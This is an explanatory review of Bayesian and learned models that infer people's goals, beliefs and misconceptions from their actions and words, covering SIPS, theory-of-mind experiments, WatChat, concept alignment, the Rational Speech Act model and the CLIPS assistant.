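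No single model fitted all three tasks best, and Baker and colleagues chose the noise level and other settings separately for each task. So an assistant's designer has to decide in advance whether goals can change or include stops, or build a system that can infer which applies. The experimenters also made the problem easier by telling participants that the dot had a purpose and, in the first two tasks, by marking every possible destination. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to goals that concern someone else, such as helping another figure up a hill or getting in its way.

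### Why planning for every goal takes too long

The observer scores an action by comparing it with the alternatives, so it has to plan a route to every goal on the list. This is easy on a grid of 153 squares. But if the maze also contains keys and locked doors, the observer has to track which keys the person holds and which doors are open, and each of these yes-or-no facts can double the number of possible situations.

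In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) used a game in which a player moves through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The game has about 100,000 possible situations, and a computer security task in the same paper has about 10^30. The standard way to find the best action in every situation is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each situation from the values of those it can lead to. In several of the paper's tasks, the values often had not settled after a million iterations.

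People usually plan only a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. An observer who assumes this only has to simulate a few steps at a time, and can also make sense of plans that fail.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turned that assumption into an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which models a person as planning in short bursts.

Each burst begins with a random search budget, the number of situations the simulated person will consider before acting. After each situation, the person has a 5 per cent chance of losing patience, and the search ends the second time this happens. The average budget is 38 situations, and very short and very long searches are both rare.

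Within that budget, the simulated person uses a noisy version of A* search, a standard route-finding method. A* gives every situation s a score

f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

where c(s) is the number of steps taken to reach it and h(s) is a quick estimate of the number still to go. Ordinary A* always explores the situation with the lowest score next. The noisy version picks situations at random with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), so it usually explores the most promising ones. If two candidates differ by one step and γ = 0.5, it explores the worse one 12 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.1, the usual setting in the paper, it does so about once in 22,000 choices.

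When the budget runs out, the simulated person follows the path to the last situation selected, even if the path ends well short of the goal. They plan again only when they reach the end of this partial plan or something unexpected happens.

To infer a real person's goal, SIPS runs many such simulations alongside the person's actions:

1. It draws a set of hypotheses, called particles. Each consists of a goal and a plan, which is empty at first, and all have equal weight.
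2. When the person acts, SIPS checks whether each particle's plan covers this moment. It runs the planner only for particles whose plans have run out or no longer apply.
3. It multiplies each particle's weight by how well the particle predicted what happened. The total weight of all the particles that share a goal gives the probability of that goal.
4. If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, SIPS resamples, which means that it copies the heavy particles and drops the light ones.
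5. It can then rejuvenate the particles by proposing changes to them. One kind of change swaps in a different goal, usually one close to where the person is now. The other goes back to about the moment when the particle's path departed from the person's actual path, and plans again from there. SIPS accepts or rejects each change with a probability that keeps the particles consistent with Bayes' rule.

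Most of the reduction in computation comes from the second step, because a particle that already contains a plan for the next six moves needs no further planning while the person makes those moves.

Rejuvenation matters because SIPS penalizes small prediction errors heavily. It treats observed positions as almost exact, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square. A particle that is one square off therefore gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one that is exactly right, so a good hypothesis can disappear after a single unlucky prediction.

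### Inferring a goal the person can no longer reach

In one game, the player wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. They pick up a key, which they might need for any of the three gems, so SIPS's inference remains uncertain. Then they walk past the door to the red gem without opening it, and the probability of red falls. At step 19, they ignore two more keys at the bottom of the maze and turn towards the first door on the way to the blue gem. SIPS now assigns blue the highest probability. At step 21, they use their only key on that door and can't open the next one.

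SIPS keeps its estimate for the blue gem after this failure because the simulated person makes the same mistake. The simulated person's estimate of the remaining distance ignores locked doors, so squares near the blue gem look promising. If the search budget runs out before they discover the second door, they set off with a plan that wastes the key. An assistant that had inferred the goal at step 19 would have had two steps left to mention the other keys.

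Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two other methods on this game. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning computes the best action in each situation for every goal, then assumes the person follows it with Boltzmann noise. It rated red the most likely goal, even after the player had walked past the red door. Once the key was gone, no gem was within reach and the method's estimates stopped changing. The other method, plan recognition as planning, compares the length of the person's path with the shortest path to each goal. It assumes the person can still reach every goal, so after the failure it went back to rating all three gems equally likely.

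### How well SIPS performed

To test whether SIPS infers goals as people do, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the player's goal in ten games, six of which involved a failed or roundabout plan. SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This was a pilot study, and the researchers had designed most of the games to include the kind of mistake that SIPS can represent.

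The 0.51 comes from an "oracle" version of the rival method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it advance access to the recorded games so that it could concentrate on the situations that would come up. No real assistant could have this information. The ordinary version samples situations at random, and in the keys game it rated all three gems equal throughout.

A larger comparison measured how often each method ranked the true goal first. These are the figures three-quarters of the way through each recording:

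| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Ordinary rival | Oracle rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger to a destination | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

At this point the oracle was more accurate than SIPS on all four tasks. A quarter of the way through, when help is usually more useful, SIPS was more accurate on every task except the server task. In the keys game, for example, SIPS ranked the right gem first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the oracle.

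SIPS also had an advantage in these tests, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect plans with SIPS's own simulated person, using the same settings. When they generated plans for the block task with a cruder estimate of the remaining distance, accuracy dropped from 0.87 to 0.43. The most informative check used 30 recordings from each of five people. SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of cases in the keys game and 73 per cent in the block task, compared with 33 and 20 per cent for guessing. These results are encouraging, but five people are too few to show much about how performance varies from one person to another.

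In the keys game, SIPS took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, the ordinary rival 154 and the oracle 7. The ordinary rival spent most of its time on preparation. It needed 3,326 seconds before the first step and 0.12 seconds for each later step, compared with 3.3 and 0.7 for SIPS. The methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages, so the number of situations each one examined is a fairer measure. SIPS examined about 2,100, the ordinary rival about 250,000 and the oracle about 10,000. On the other three tasks, the oracle was faster than SIPS.

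The speed and accuracy figures come from a version of SIPS without rejuvenation. Examples like the wasted key needed rejuvenation, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as hard to tune and sometimes slow. They did not show that one configuration can be this fast and also recover from badly failed plans.

### Wrong goals, wrong plans and slips

People can make a mistake while carrying out a good plan, such as pressing the wrong button, or they can plan for the wrong goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the simulated person in SIPS to include both kinds of mistake. At each step, the simulated person's goal has a small chance of changing into a similar one, as when someone spelling "pear" with blocks has "paer" in mind, and it can later change back. The simulated person also has a small chance, 5 per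 cent in the best-fitting version, of doing something other than the planned action.

People who watched someone stack the letters "paer" guessed that the intended word was "pear" as soon as all four letters were in place, and the extended model made the same inference. A Boltzmann model gave a higher ranking to words like "reap", which take fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Alanqary and colleagues compared the models with the judgements of 18 people in the keys game and 27 in the block task. The extended model's correlations with people's average judgements were 0.87 in the keys game and 0.86 in the block task, higher overall than those of the Boltzmann model or any version with one kind of mistake removed. However, models that allowed only for slips fitted people's judgements slightly better when a player in the keys game took a few false steps and corrected them. The Boltzmann model also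 did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the person could undo them in one or two moves, so they looked like slips. The extended model is most useful when mistakes are long or irreversible, which is also when a person most needs help.

An assistant should respond differently to each kind of mistake. It can tell the person how to spell "pear", warn them before they use their last key, and usually ignore a dropped block. Human observers are not very good at telling these kinds apart. Participants noticed a mistake 81 per cent of the time in the keys game and 70 per cent in the block task, but they correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. They could often infer the goal without being able to say what had gone wrong.

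### When the list of goals is very long

All the methods so far start from a short list of goals. People could want almost anything, and even a quick simulation becomes slow if an assistant has to run it for every possible goal. The number of search steps can be as high as the number of goals times the search budget times the number of actions, so 800 goals, a budget of 100 and ten actions could require up to 800,000 steps.

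*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang et al., 2024) proposes that people avoid this by guessing first and checking afterwards. It tests the idea on the block task without giving observers a list of words. The person stacking the blocks could be spelling any English word of three to eight letters, and the blocks in each scenario allowed between 145 and 807 words.

The algorithm extends SIPS. After every move, it quickly generates a few words that could complete the letters already stacked, using statistics about which letters tend to go together. Then it uses inverse planning to check whether someone spelling each word would have made the moves seen so far, and drops words that fit badly. It also corrects for how likely each word was to be generated, so that a word does not score well for that reason alone.

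For example, someone stacking letter blocks to spell a word puts "i" on top of "nk", and "pink" comes to an observer's mind. The person then puts "t" on top of the "p" block. Guessing alone would keep "pink" as a possibility, since it is still a natural way to complete "ink". The planning check rules it out because a person spelling "pink" would not have covered the letter they needed next.

One hundred people each watched eight of 16 scenarios and typed in their guesses as the tower grew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much each model's guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The combined algorithm came closest to people's guesses, but by a small margin. It scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many hypotheses it kept, while guessing without the check scored between 0.30 and 0.32 and full inverse planning over every possible word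 scored 0.31. Two halves of the human participants scored 0.44 when compared with each other.

The algorithm matched people best when it kept only two hypotheses, but this also made it vulnerable to some of their errors. In one scenario designed to mislead, the first moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and both the people and the algorithm kept favoring those words even after the evidence counted against them. An assistant doesn't need to copy this limit. With ten hypotheses, the average probability that the algorithm gave to the true word rose from 0.15 to 0.18. Both figures are low, partly because they include guesses made after only a few moves.

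The method still relies on a dictionary and on knowing which partial results tend to go together. For words, that knowledge comes from letter statistics. In a kitchen, it would include knowing that boiled water often goes with tea, pasta or a hot-water bottle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting such knowledge from large language models.

### Learning the inference from data

Inverse planning requires a hand-written model of how the world works and how people move through it. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that such models rarely hold outside controlled settings. They trained a neural network to infer mental states directly from the paths people take.

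Earlier networks of this kind could predict behaviour, but nobody could tell which of their internal numbers represented desires and which represented beliefs. Doering and colleagues built a network with a bottleneck. The network first uses a pedestrian's previous walks to estimate their preferences and which places they believe are open. It then predicts today's destination from only those estimates and the path so far. A designer can read and change the estimates. When Doering and colleagues replaced a preference for attending class with one for food, the predictions shifted towards places to eat.

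They trained the network on 2,040 simulated walks by 15 simulated pedestrians, with 24 possible destinations, and compared it with a Bayesian inverse planner. When half of a walk was visible, the network identified the right destination 36.3 per cent of the time and the planner 34.8 per cent. When the whole walk was visible, the network was right 55.6 per cent of the time and the planner 93.1 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the network averages over all the points on the path, which gives little weight to the last one, the destination itself. The planner also benefits from assuming that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, which is how the simulator moves them.

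The network did about as well with pedestrians it had never seen, at 56.9 per cent for whole walks. But it learned from the simulator's records of what each pedestrian wanted and believed, and no such records exist for real people. Like most inverse planners, it also chooses from a fixed list of destinations. Doering and colleagues have shown that a network can learn readable estimates of what someone wants. They have not tested it where a hand-written model is wrong, which would be the reason to use it.

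### How goal inference fails

If the true goal is missing from the list, Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the wrong ones. Suppose a player is just exploring the maze, and five of their moves have a probability of 0.0001 if they want the red gem and 0.00001 if they want either of the other two. Red explains the moves very badly, but after rescaling it has a probability of 83 per cent. The probabilities before rescaling are a warning sign, because they are all far lower than they would normally be for a correct goal. A designer can check for this problem by adding a goal called "something else", under which the player picks at random from four moves at each step. With a prior of only 5 per cent, "something else" would end up at 56 per cent and red at about 36.

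Early overconfidence is harder to spot because the system seems to be working well. When a player set off towards the yellow gem and then turned back for a key they needed to reach the blue one, the path-length method had almost ruled out blue and took many steps to recover. SIPS without rejuvenation may have a similar problem. In the keys game, it ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of recordings after a quarter of the recording, and still in 74 per cent after three-quarters. This may be because it had dropped the right goal early and had no way to bring it back. An assistant's designer can test for this by checking whether accuracy keeps improving as the person does more.

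A hand-written model of the world can also be wrong about what actions do. For every task, SIPS required a hand-written list of the available actions, what each one requires and what it changes, as well as a suitable way to estimate the remaining distance to the goal. Every new kitchen or office would require the same work. If the assistant's model leaves out that the office coffee machine also dispenses hot water, someone who walks past the kettle with a cup and a teabag will appear to have decided against tea.

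## Modelling what a person believes and how they learn

A person's beliefs about the office can also be wrong. Someone who wrongly thinks the coffee machine dispenses hot water will walk past the kettle with a teabag. An assistant that knows the machine doesn't dispense hot water will conclude that they no longer want tea. To avoid this mistake, the assistant has to infer what people believe as well as what they want.

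### Inferring beliefs and desires together

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

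If the student thinks the Mexican truck is behind the building, walking past the Korean truck suggests that he wants Mexican food, but if he thinks the Lebanese truck is there, it suggests that he wants Lebanese food. An observer therefore has to consider his desires and beliefs together.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the six pairs in the table start out equally likely. The student walks past the Korean truck with probability 0.9 if he believes his favourite is behind the building, and 0.1 otherwise. Once he sees the Lebanese truck, he turns back with probability 0.05 if it is his favourite, and 0.95 otherwise.

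| Favourite | Truck he expects | After he walks past | After he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 40.9% | 71.8% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 40.9% | 3.8% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Korean | Mexican | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Korean | Lebanese | 4.5% | 8.0% |

After the walk, the observer still considers each expectation 50 per cent likely, but knows that the student's favourite probably matches what he expects to find. When the student turns back, Lebanese food becomes an unlikely favourite, so the probability that he had expected the Mexican truck rises to 80 per cent, even though he turned back only after finding out what was there.

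Baker and colleagues' model does this with a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process for someone who can't see the whole state of the world. For a single action, its inference is

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × prior

The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then chooses each action by the Boltzmann rule, with a small penalty for each step.

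Sixteen people watched animations of 73 such scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared their model with three rivals. In the first, the student already knows where every truck is. In the second, he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third leaves out his mental states and predicts people's ratings from whether he moves towards or away from each truck.

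In a further experiment, 176 participants had to infer the locations of three food carts from the path of someone who could see them. The participants knew which carts the person preferred, and that the two best might be closed. If the person sees the north cart, goes to look at the west one, and returns to eat at the north, the favourite is probably in the west and closed. Otherwise the person would have eaten there or gone on to check the east. An assistant could use the same reasoning to learn about things that only its user can see.

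The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, on scenarios that Baker and colleagues had not used to fit the model.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

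The movement rule matched the full model on beliefs, but it needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and a different 48 for the second. The full model used the same principles for both. The full model's 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios fell into seven types and people's desire ratings barely varied within a type. When Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model no longer predicted differences in desire ratings, though it still predicted some of the variation in belief ratings.

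Human judgement is again the standard here, but Baker and colleagues point out that people may assume others are rational when they aren't. An assistant that copied human judgement would then copy that error.

### Judging sentences about beliefs

Three ratings can describe what someone expects behind a building, but describing most beliefs takes a sentence, such as "she thinks the key might be in box 1 or box 3". In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) built a model that estimates how likely such a sentence is to be true from the person's actions. They used the keys-and-gems game with some of the keys hidden in boxes, so that the boxes a player opens show where they expect to find keys.

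A small language model first translates the sentence into a logical formula, while a grammar blocks any output that isn't a valid formula. In a test on 125 sentences, 91 per cent of the translations had the right meaning, compared with 69 per cent without the grammar.

In these formulas, words about belief stand for probability thresholds. A player who thinks a key "might" be in a box gives that a probability of at least 0.20. "Believes" requires at least 0.75 and "must" at least 0.95. A player "knows" something if they believe it and it is true, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. This is one way the model differs from human judgement.

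Inverse planning then considers every combination of the player's goal, the contents of the boxes and the player's initial beliefs. The model rates a sentence by how well the combinations that make it true explain the player's actions, compared with those that make it false.

In one game the player walks away from box 3, and both people and the model rate "the player believes that box 3 is empty" as likely. The player then finds box 2 empty and heads back towards box 3. Their ratings of that statement fall, but their ratings of "the player *initially* believed that box 3 was empty" fall less. The player may have been sure that box 3 was empty, or may just have thought box 2 was a better choice.

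Forty-two people wrote sentences about the players' beliefs, and about 190 others rated a selection of them. The model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.10 for a version that assumed players already knew where the keys were. GPT-4o did best among the general-purpose language models, at 0.52, but it often gave high ratings to statements that people thought unlikely. This comparison is weak evidence about current systems, because Ying and colleagues had fitted the thresholds to the same ratings, which favoured their model, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The drop to 0.10 is better evidence that judging these sentences requires a model of what the player doesn't know.

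An assistant with this ability could check whether "she doesn't know that the key is in box 2" is probably true before deciding whether to tell her. The method does not yet scale well. Even in these small mazes, it considers up to about 5,900 combinations, which takes up to 20 seconds per action.

### How people learn from a few examples

In both these models, beliefs change only when someone sees a truck or opens a box. People also generalise, often from very few examples. Cognitive scientists model this as Bayesian inference over structured hypotheses, such as rules, categories and causal relationships.

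A number game that Tenenbaum studied in the late 1990s shows why a few examples can be enough. A computer has a secret rule that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and it shows the learner a few of them at random. If a rule h fits |h| numbers, each of those numbers has a probability of 1/|h| of being shown. The likelihood of n examples is therefore

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

if they all fit the rule, and zero otherwise. This is called the size principle. A rule that fits fewer numbers makes each matching example more probable, and its advantage multiplies with every example.

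Suppose the learner considers just three rules, with invented priors that favour the most familiar one. The examples are 16, 8 and 64, which fit all three.

| Rule | Numbers that fit | Prior | After 16 | After 16, 8 | After 16, 8, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 80% | 53% | 16% | 3% |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 15% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Powers of two, from 2 | 6 | 5% | 27% | 71% | 94% |

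None of the examples contradicts "even numbers", but it would be a strange coincidence for three random even numbers all to be powers of two. If the examples did come from "even numbers", the learner would be almost certain of a false rule despite having reasoned correctly. An assistant with this model of learning could predict the mistake from the examples the person had seen.

Without a sensible prior, the size principle would favour hypotheses that are too narrow. "Powers of two except 32" fits only five numbers, so it makes the three examples 1.7 times as likely as "powers of two" does, yet hardly anyone would think of it. One explanation is that people's hypotheses resemble short computer programs, and that longer programs have lower priors. "Start at 2 and keep doubling" is a short program, and leaving out 32 takes an extra instruction. On this view, learning a concept means writing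 a program that would have produced the examples.

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied this idea to handwriting in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. Their system represented each character as a program that draws it stroke by stroke, and it learned from 30 alphabets which strokes and combinations of strokes are common. The researchers then gave it one example of an unfamiliar character and tested whether it could find another drawing of that character among 20 characters. It was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 8 per cent for the best neural network they tested. When it drew new examples of a character, most judges could not reliably tell its drawings from people's.

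Neural networks have since caught up on the recognition task. In a 2019 progress report, *The Omniglot challenge*, the same researchers listed a network with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, although it had trained on an enlarged set of characters. They found less progress on drawing and inventing characters. By 2023, Boutin and colleagues reported in *Diffusion Models as Artists* that image generators had started to close the gap with people in drawing from one example, but were still less original. So a machine doesn't need explicit programs to recognise a character from one example. The reason to use such programs in an assistant is that they may describe how its user learns.

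### When someone chooses the examples

The inference a learner can draw from an example depends on how the example was chosen. If the learner picks 16, 8 and 64 and the computer confirms that each one fits, the size principle no longer applies. The computer would have confirmed these numbers under all three rules, so the rules' probabilities stay at 80, 15 and 5 per cent.

A teacher chooses examples with the learner's conclusions in mind. A teacher who wants to convey "multiples of four" with two examples would do better to choose 12 and 20 than 8 and 16, because 8 and 16 suggest powers of two. A learner who knows that a teacher chose 8 and 16 therefore has an extra reason to doubt "multiples of four".

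People also adjust what they do when they are teaching a machine. In *Showing versus doing* (2016), Ho and colleagues found that people behaved differently when demonstrating a task than when simply doing it, and that even a standard algorithm for inferring rewards learned better from the demonstrations. A system that models teaching can learn more from them, because it can also infer why the person chose that demonstration over another. If someone steps on every colour of tile to show a robot that all of them are safe, a robot that doesn't model teaching might infer that the person prefers longer routes.

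In *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023) use the term "inferential social learning" for how people use everyday psychology to learn from others and help them learn. They argue that machines should be able to do both, which takes more than predicting behaviour or imitating a smile. The paper proposes a research goal and does not provide evidence that such machines work.

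### Correcting a programmer's misconceptions

To help someone learn, an assistant has to work out what they have misunderstood. WatChat, the system that explains surprising results to programmers, treats a misconception as a bug in the programmer's mental model of the language. Chandra, Collins and colleagues (2024) wrote an interpreter, the software that runs a program, for part of JavaScript and added 32 possible bugs that can each be switched on or off. Each combination of bugs produces a "misinterpreter" that runs programs the way a confused programmer might expect.

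When a programmer asks why a program gave a certain result, WatChat looks for the most probable combination of bugs that would have given a different result. The bugs all have the same prior probability, so it ranks explanations with fewer bugs higher. There are about four billion combinations, but a constraint solver finds an answer within milliseconds because it can rule out large groups of them at once.

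For example, a programmer sorts the list 3, 4, 11, 10 and asks for item number 1. JavaScript returns 11, because it sorts numbers as if they were text (10, 11, 3, 4) and counts positions from zero. WatChat asks what the programmer expected:

| Expected result | Likely misconception |
|---|---|
| 4 | JavaScript sorts numbers by size |
| 10 | JavaScript counts positions from one |
| 3 | Both |

It then explains only the points that the programmer seems to have wrong.

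A second version, for the version-control program Git, also uses the programmer's actions as evidence. People who create a new branch, a separate line of work, usually switch to it straight away. If someone doesn't, they may believe Git has already switched for them, so WatChat gives that misconception extra weight.

Chandra and colleagues compared WatChat's explanations of 11 surprising results with 200 written by 25 people and 55 written by GPT-4. WatChat's averaged 297 characters, people's 272 and GPT-4's 1,343. Coders found errors in none of WatChat's explanations, 6 per cent of people's and 35 per cent of GPT-4's. In the JavaScript examples, WatChat and people usually changed their explanation when the programmer had expected a different result, while GPT-4 often explained the same points regardless. The researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and had not tried to improve its instructions.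 They have not tested whether WatChat's explanations clear up anyone's confusion.

WatChat can only find misconceptions that its developers have listed. The comparison revealed two gaps in the Git version, and each took about ten minutes to fix. But if the programmer made a typing error, WatChat cannot represent this and may correct a belief that the programmer doesn't hold.

### Mistaking ignorance for preference

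Programmers who use WatChat have already said that something surprised them, but most people who misunderstand a situation don't say so, and their behaviour can look like a deliberate choice.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system has to work out which concepts a person is using, which the paper calls concept alignment, before it can infer their values. For example, an observer who sees someone standing in a bike lane, and assumes that this person knows what a bike lane is, might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

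The formal version builds on the maze model in which people leave obstacles out of their plans. Let T be the rules by which the world really works, and T̃ the simplified version that the person plans with. Standard methods infer the reward function R from a path ζ by assuming that the person planned with T. Rane and colleagues infer both unknowns together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

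They also give an upper bound on how much worse a system could perform if it ignores T̃:

gap ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃)

Here γ is the discount rate and R_max is the largest reward. The difference is 0 if the person understands the world perfectly, and 2 if they are certain that an open door is locked. At γ = 0.9, the locked-door mistake gives a bound of 180 times R_max. The values of two plans can never differ by more than 20 times R_max at that discount rate, so the bound adds nothing in this case. The bound shows how the possible damage grows with the mismatch, but it doesn't predict how much damage will occur.

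For evidence that the problem occurs, Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walls have gaps, marked in a slightly lighter colour, which a person may not notice. In two of the mazes, a person can reach the pink goal only through a gap. Someone who prefers pink but hasn't noticed the gaps therefore goes to pink once and to yellow twice.

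A system that inferred only rewards concluded with high confidence that this person preferred yellow, while one that also inferred whether they had noticed the gaps correctly concluded that they preferred pink. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people go to the goal they prefer, out of those they think they can reach, 90 per cent of the time. If the system assumes that everyone notices the gaps, then after one visit to pink and two to yellow, yellow is nine times as likely as pink to be the favourite. If it allows a 30 per cent chance that the person hasn't noticed them, the probability that pink is the favourite rises from 10 to 74 per cent. Even a 10 per cent chance would make the two equally likely.

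The visit to pink is the crucial evidence because it comes from the only maze where both goals are plainly within reach. Without it, the probability that the person prefers pink would be 24 per cent, since someone who prefers yellow would walk to yellow in the other two mazes.

One hundred participants watched the same paths, and 70 per cent of them correctly said that this person preferred pink. In the three easier cases, at least 98 per cent were right. The instructions had warned participants that people might miss the gaps, so the experiment shows that they can take this possibility into account, but not that they would think of it themselves. The system that inferred both unknowns also correlated more strongly with participants' answers, at 0.97 compared with 0.76, but each correlation is based on only four data points.

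Rane and colleagues had told their system that gaps were what people might miss. Outside the laboratory, an assistant has to guess what someone hasn't noticed from almost endless possibilities. It can often test a guess by telling the person about the option. One of the paper's examples is people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. People who aren't interested don't apply either, so observing someone for longer won't reveal their reason. If the assistant mentions the support and the person applies, they probably hadn't known they were eligible. If they read the message and still don't apply, lack of interest becomes more likely, although a long form could also have put them off.

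## Interpreting what a person says, with language models as components

People also tell an assistant what they want, which can reveal things that watching them never would. But most requests leave a lot out. Someone who says "pass me the knife" in a kitchen with six knives expects the listener to notice that they are about to slice bread. So an assistant has to combine the words with what it has inferred from the person's actions. One influential mathematical model makes this easier by treating speech as another kind of action, which people choose for its effect on the listener.

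### The Rational Speech Act model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Act model in 2012. In its basic form, which *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) sets out, it has three layers:

- a literal listener L₀, who knows only what each word means;
- a speaker S₁, who favours words that would lead the literal listener to the right answer;
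- a pragmatic listener L₁, who uses Bayes' rule to infer what such a speaker meant.

If the speaker is pointing out one of several faces, the layers are

L₀(face | word) ∝ P(face) if the word is true of the face, and 0 otherwise

S₁(word | face) ∝ L₀(face | word)^α

L₁(face | word) ∝ S₁(word | face) × P(face)

The speaker's equation is the Boltzmann rule again, with α in place of β. The utility of a word is the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener who hears it would pick the right face.

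*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) illustrates the model with cartoon faces. A version with two faces is small enough to work out by hand. One face has glasses, and the other has glasses and a hat. The speaker can say only "glasses" or "hat". Both faces are equally likely beforehand, and α = 1.

1. A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each face a probability of 1/2, because the word is true of both. One who hears "hat" is certain of the second face.
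2. A speaker who means the first face always says "glasses", since "hat" would be false. For a speaker who means the second face, "glasses" has a weight of 1/2 and "hat" a weight of 1, so they say "glasses" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.
3. A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" gives the first face a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4, and the second face 1/4.

In effect, the pragmatic listener reasons that someone who meant the face with the hat would probably have mentioned the hat. With a more careful speaker, at α = 4, the probability of the first face rises to 94 per cent. If the speaker doesn't know the word "hat", the probability falls back to 50 per cent, because they would say "glasses" whichever face they meant.

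The listener's prior also affects the interpretation. A listener who has watched the speaker search the room for someone in a hat might start with a probability of 0.9 for the second face. If the literal listener starts from the same prior, as in the formulas above, hearing "glasses" at α = 1 lowers that probability only to 0.81. Inverse planning can derive such a prior from a person's actions.

The model is limited in practice because a researcher has to list everything a speaker might say. That is possible when the speaker is talking about two faces, but there are too many ways to ask for a red key to list them all.

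### Three jobs for a language model

A large language model can estimate how probable a sentence is in context and can write text, including code. Researchers have used these abilities inside structured models to translate descriptions into code, propose hypotheses about what a person wants or believes, and score how likely someone with a particular plan is to say a sentence.

Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) make the case for translation in *From Word Models to World Models* and call their approach rational meaning construction. A language model turns each sentence into a piece of a probabilistic program, and Bayesian inference on the program does the reasoning. In a model of tug-of-war matches, for example, "stronger teams usually win" could become a definition, "Tom's team beat Sue's" an observation, and "will Tom's team win the final?" a query. The language model has to capture only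 the meaning of each sentence, and the program keeps the conclusions consistent with one another. Wong and colleagues demonstrated this on small examples, including reasoning about family trees, objects on a table and people's plans, and offered it as a framework for later work.

### How CLIPS interprets a request

The most complete assistant of this kind is CLIPS, described in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024). It infers a person's goal from their words and actions together, using a language model for scoring.

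CLIPS assumes that the person makes a joint plan, which covers what both they and the assistant will do, and expects the assistant to play its part. For each possible goal, it computes such a plan with a search method related to the one in SIPS, and applies the Boltzmann rule to pairs of actions:

P(person's action, assistant's action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost of reaching the goal)

This assumption spares CLIPS from modelling what the person thinks the assistant thinks they want, and so on without end.

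An instruction is then a partial summary of the joint plan. CLIPS models how the person produces one in four steps:

1. At each moment, the person decides whether to speak, with a fixed probability.
2. If they speak, they look ahead through the plan and pick out the actions worth mentioning, such as fetching a key or unlocking a door. Ordinary steps across the floor don't count.
3. They choose a few of these actions at random, up to three or four depending on the task. These form a command, such as "hand over a red key".
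4. They put the command into words. A language model that has seen 12 to 18 examples of commands with matching sentences estimates how probable each wording is.

Several commands could lead to the same sentence, so CLIPS adds up their contributions:

P(sentence | plan) = Σ P(sentence | command) × P(command | plan)

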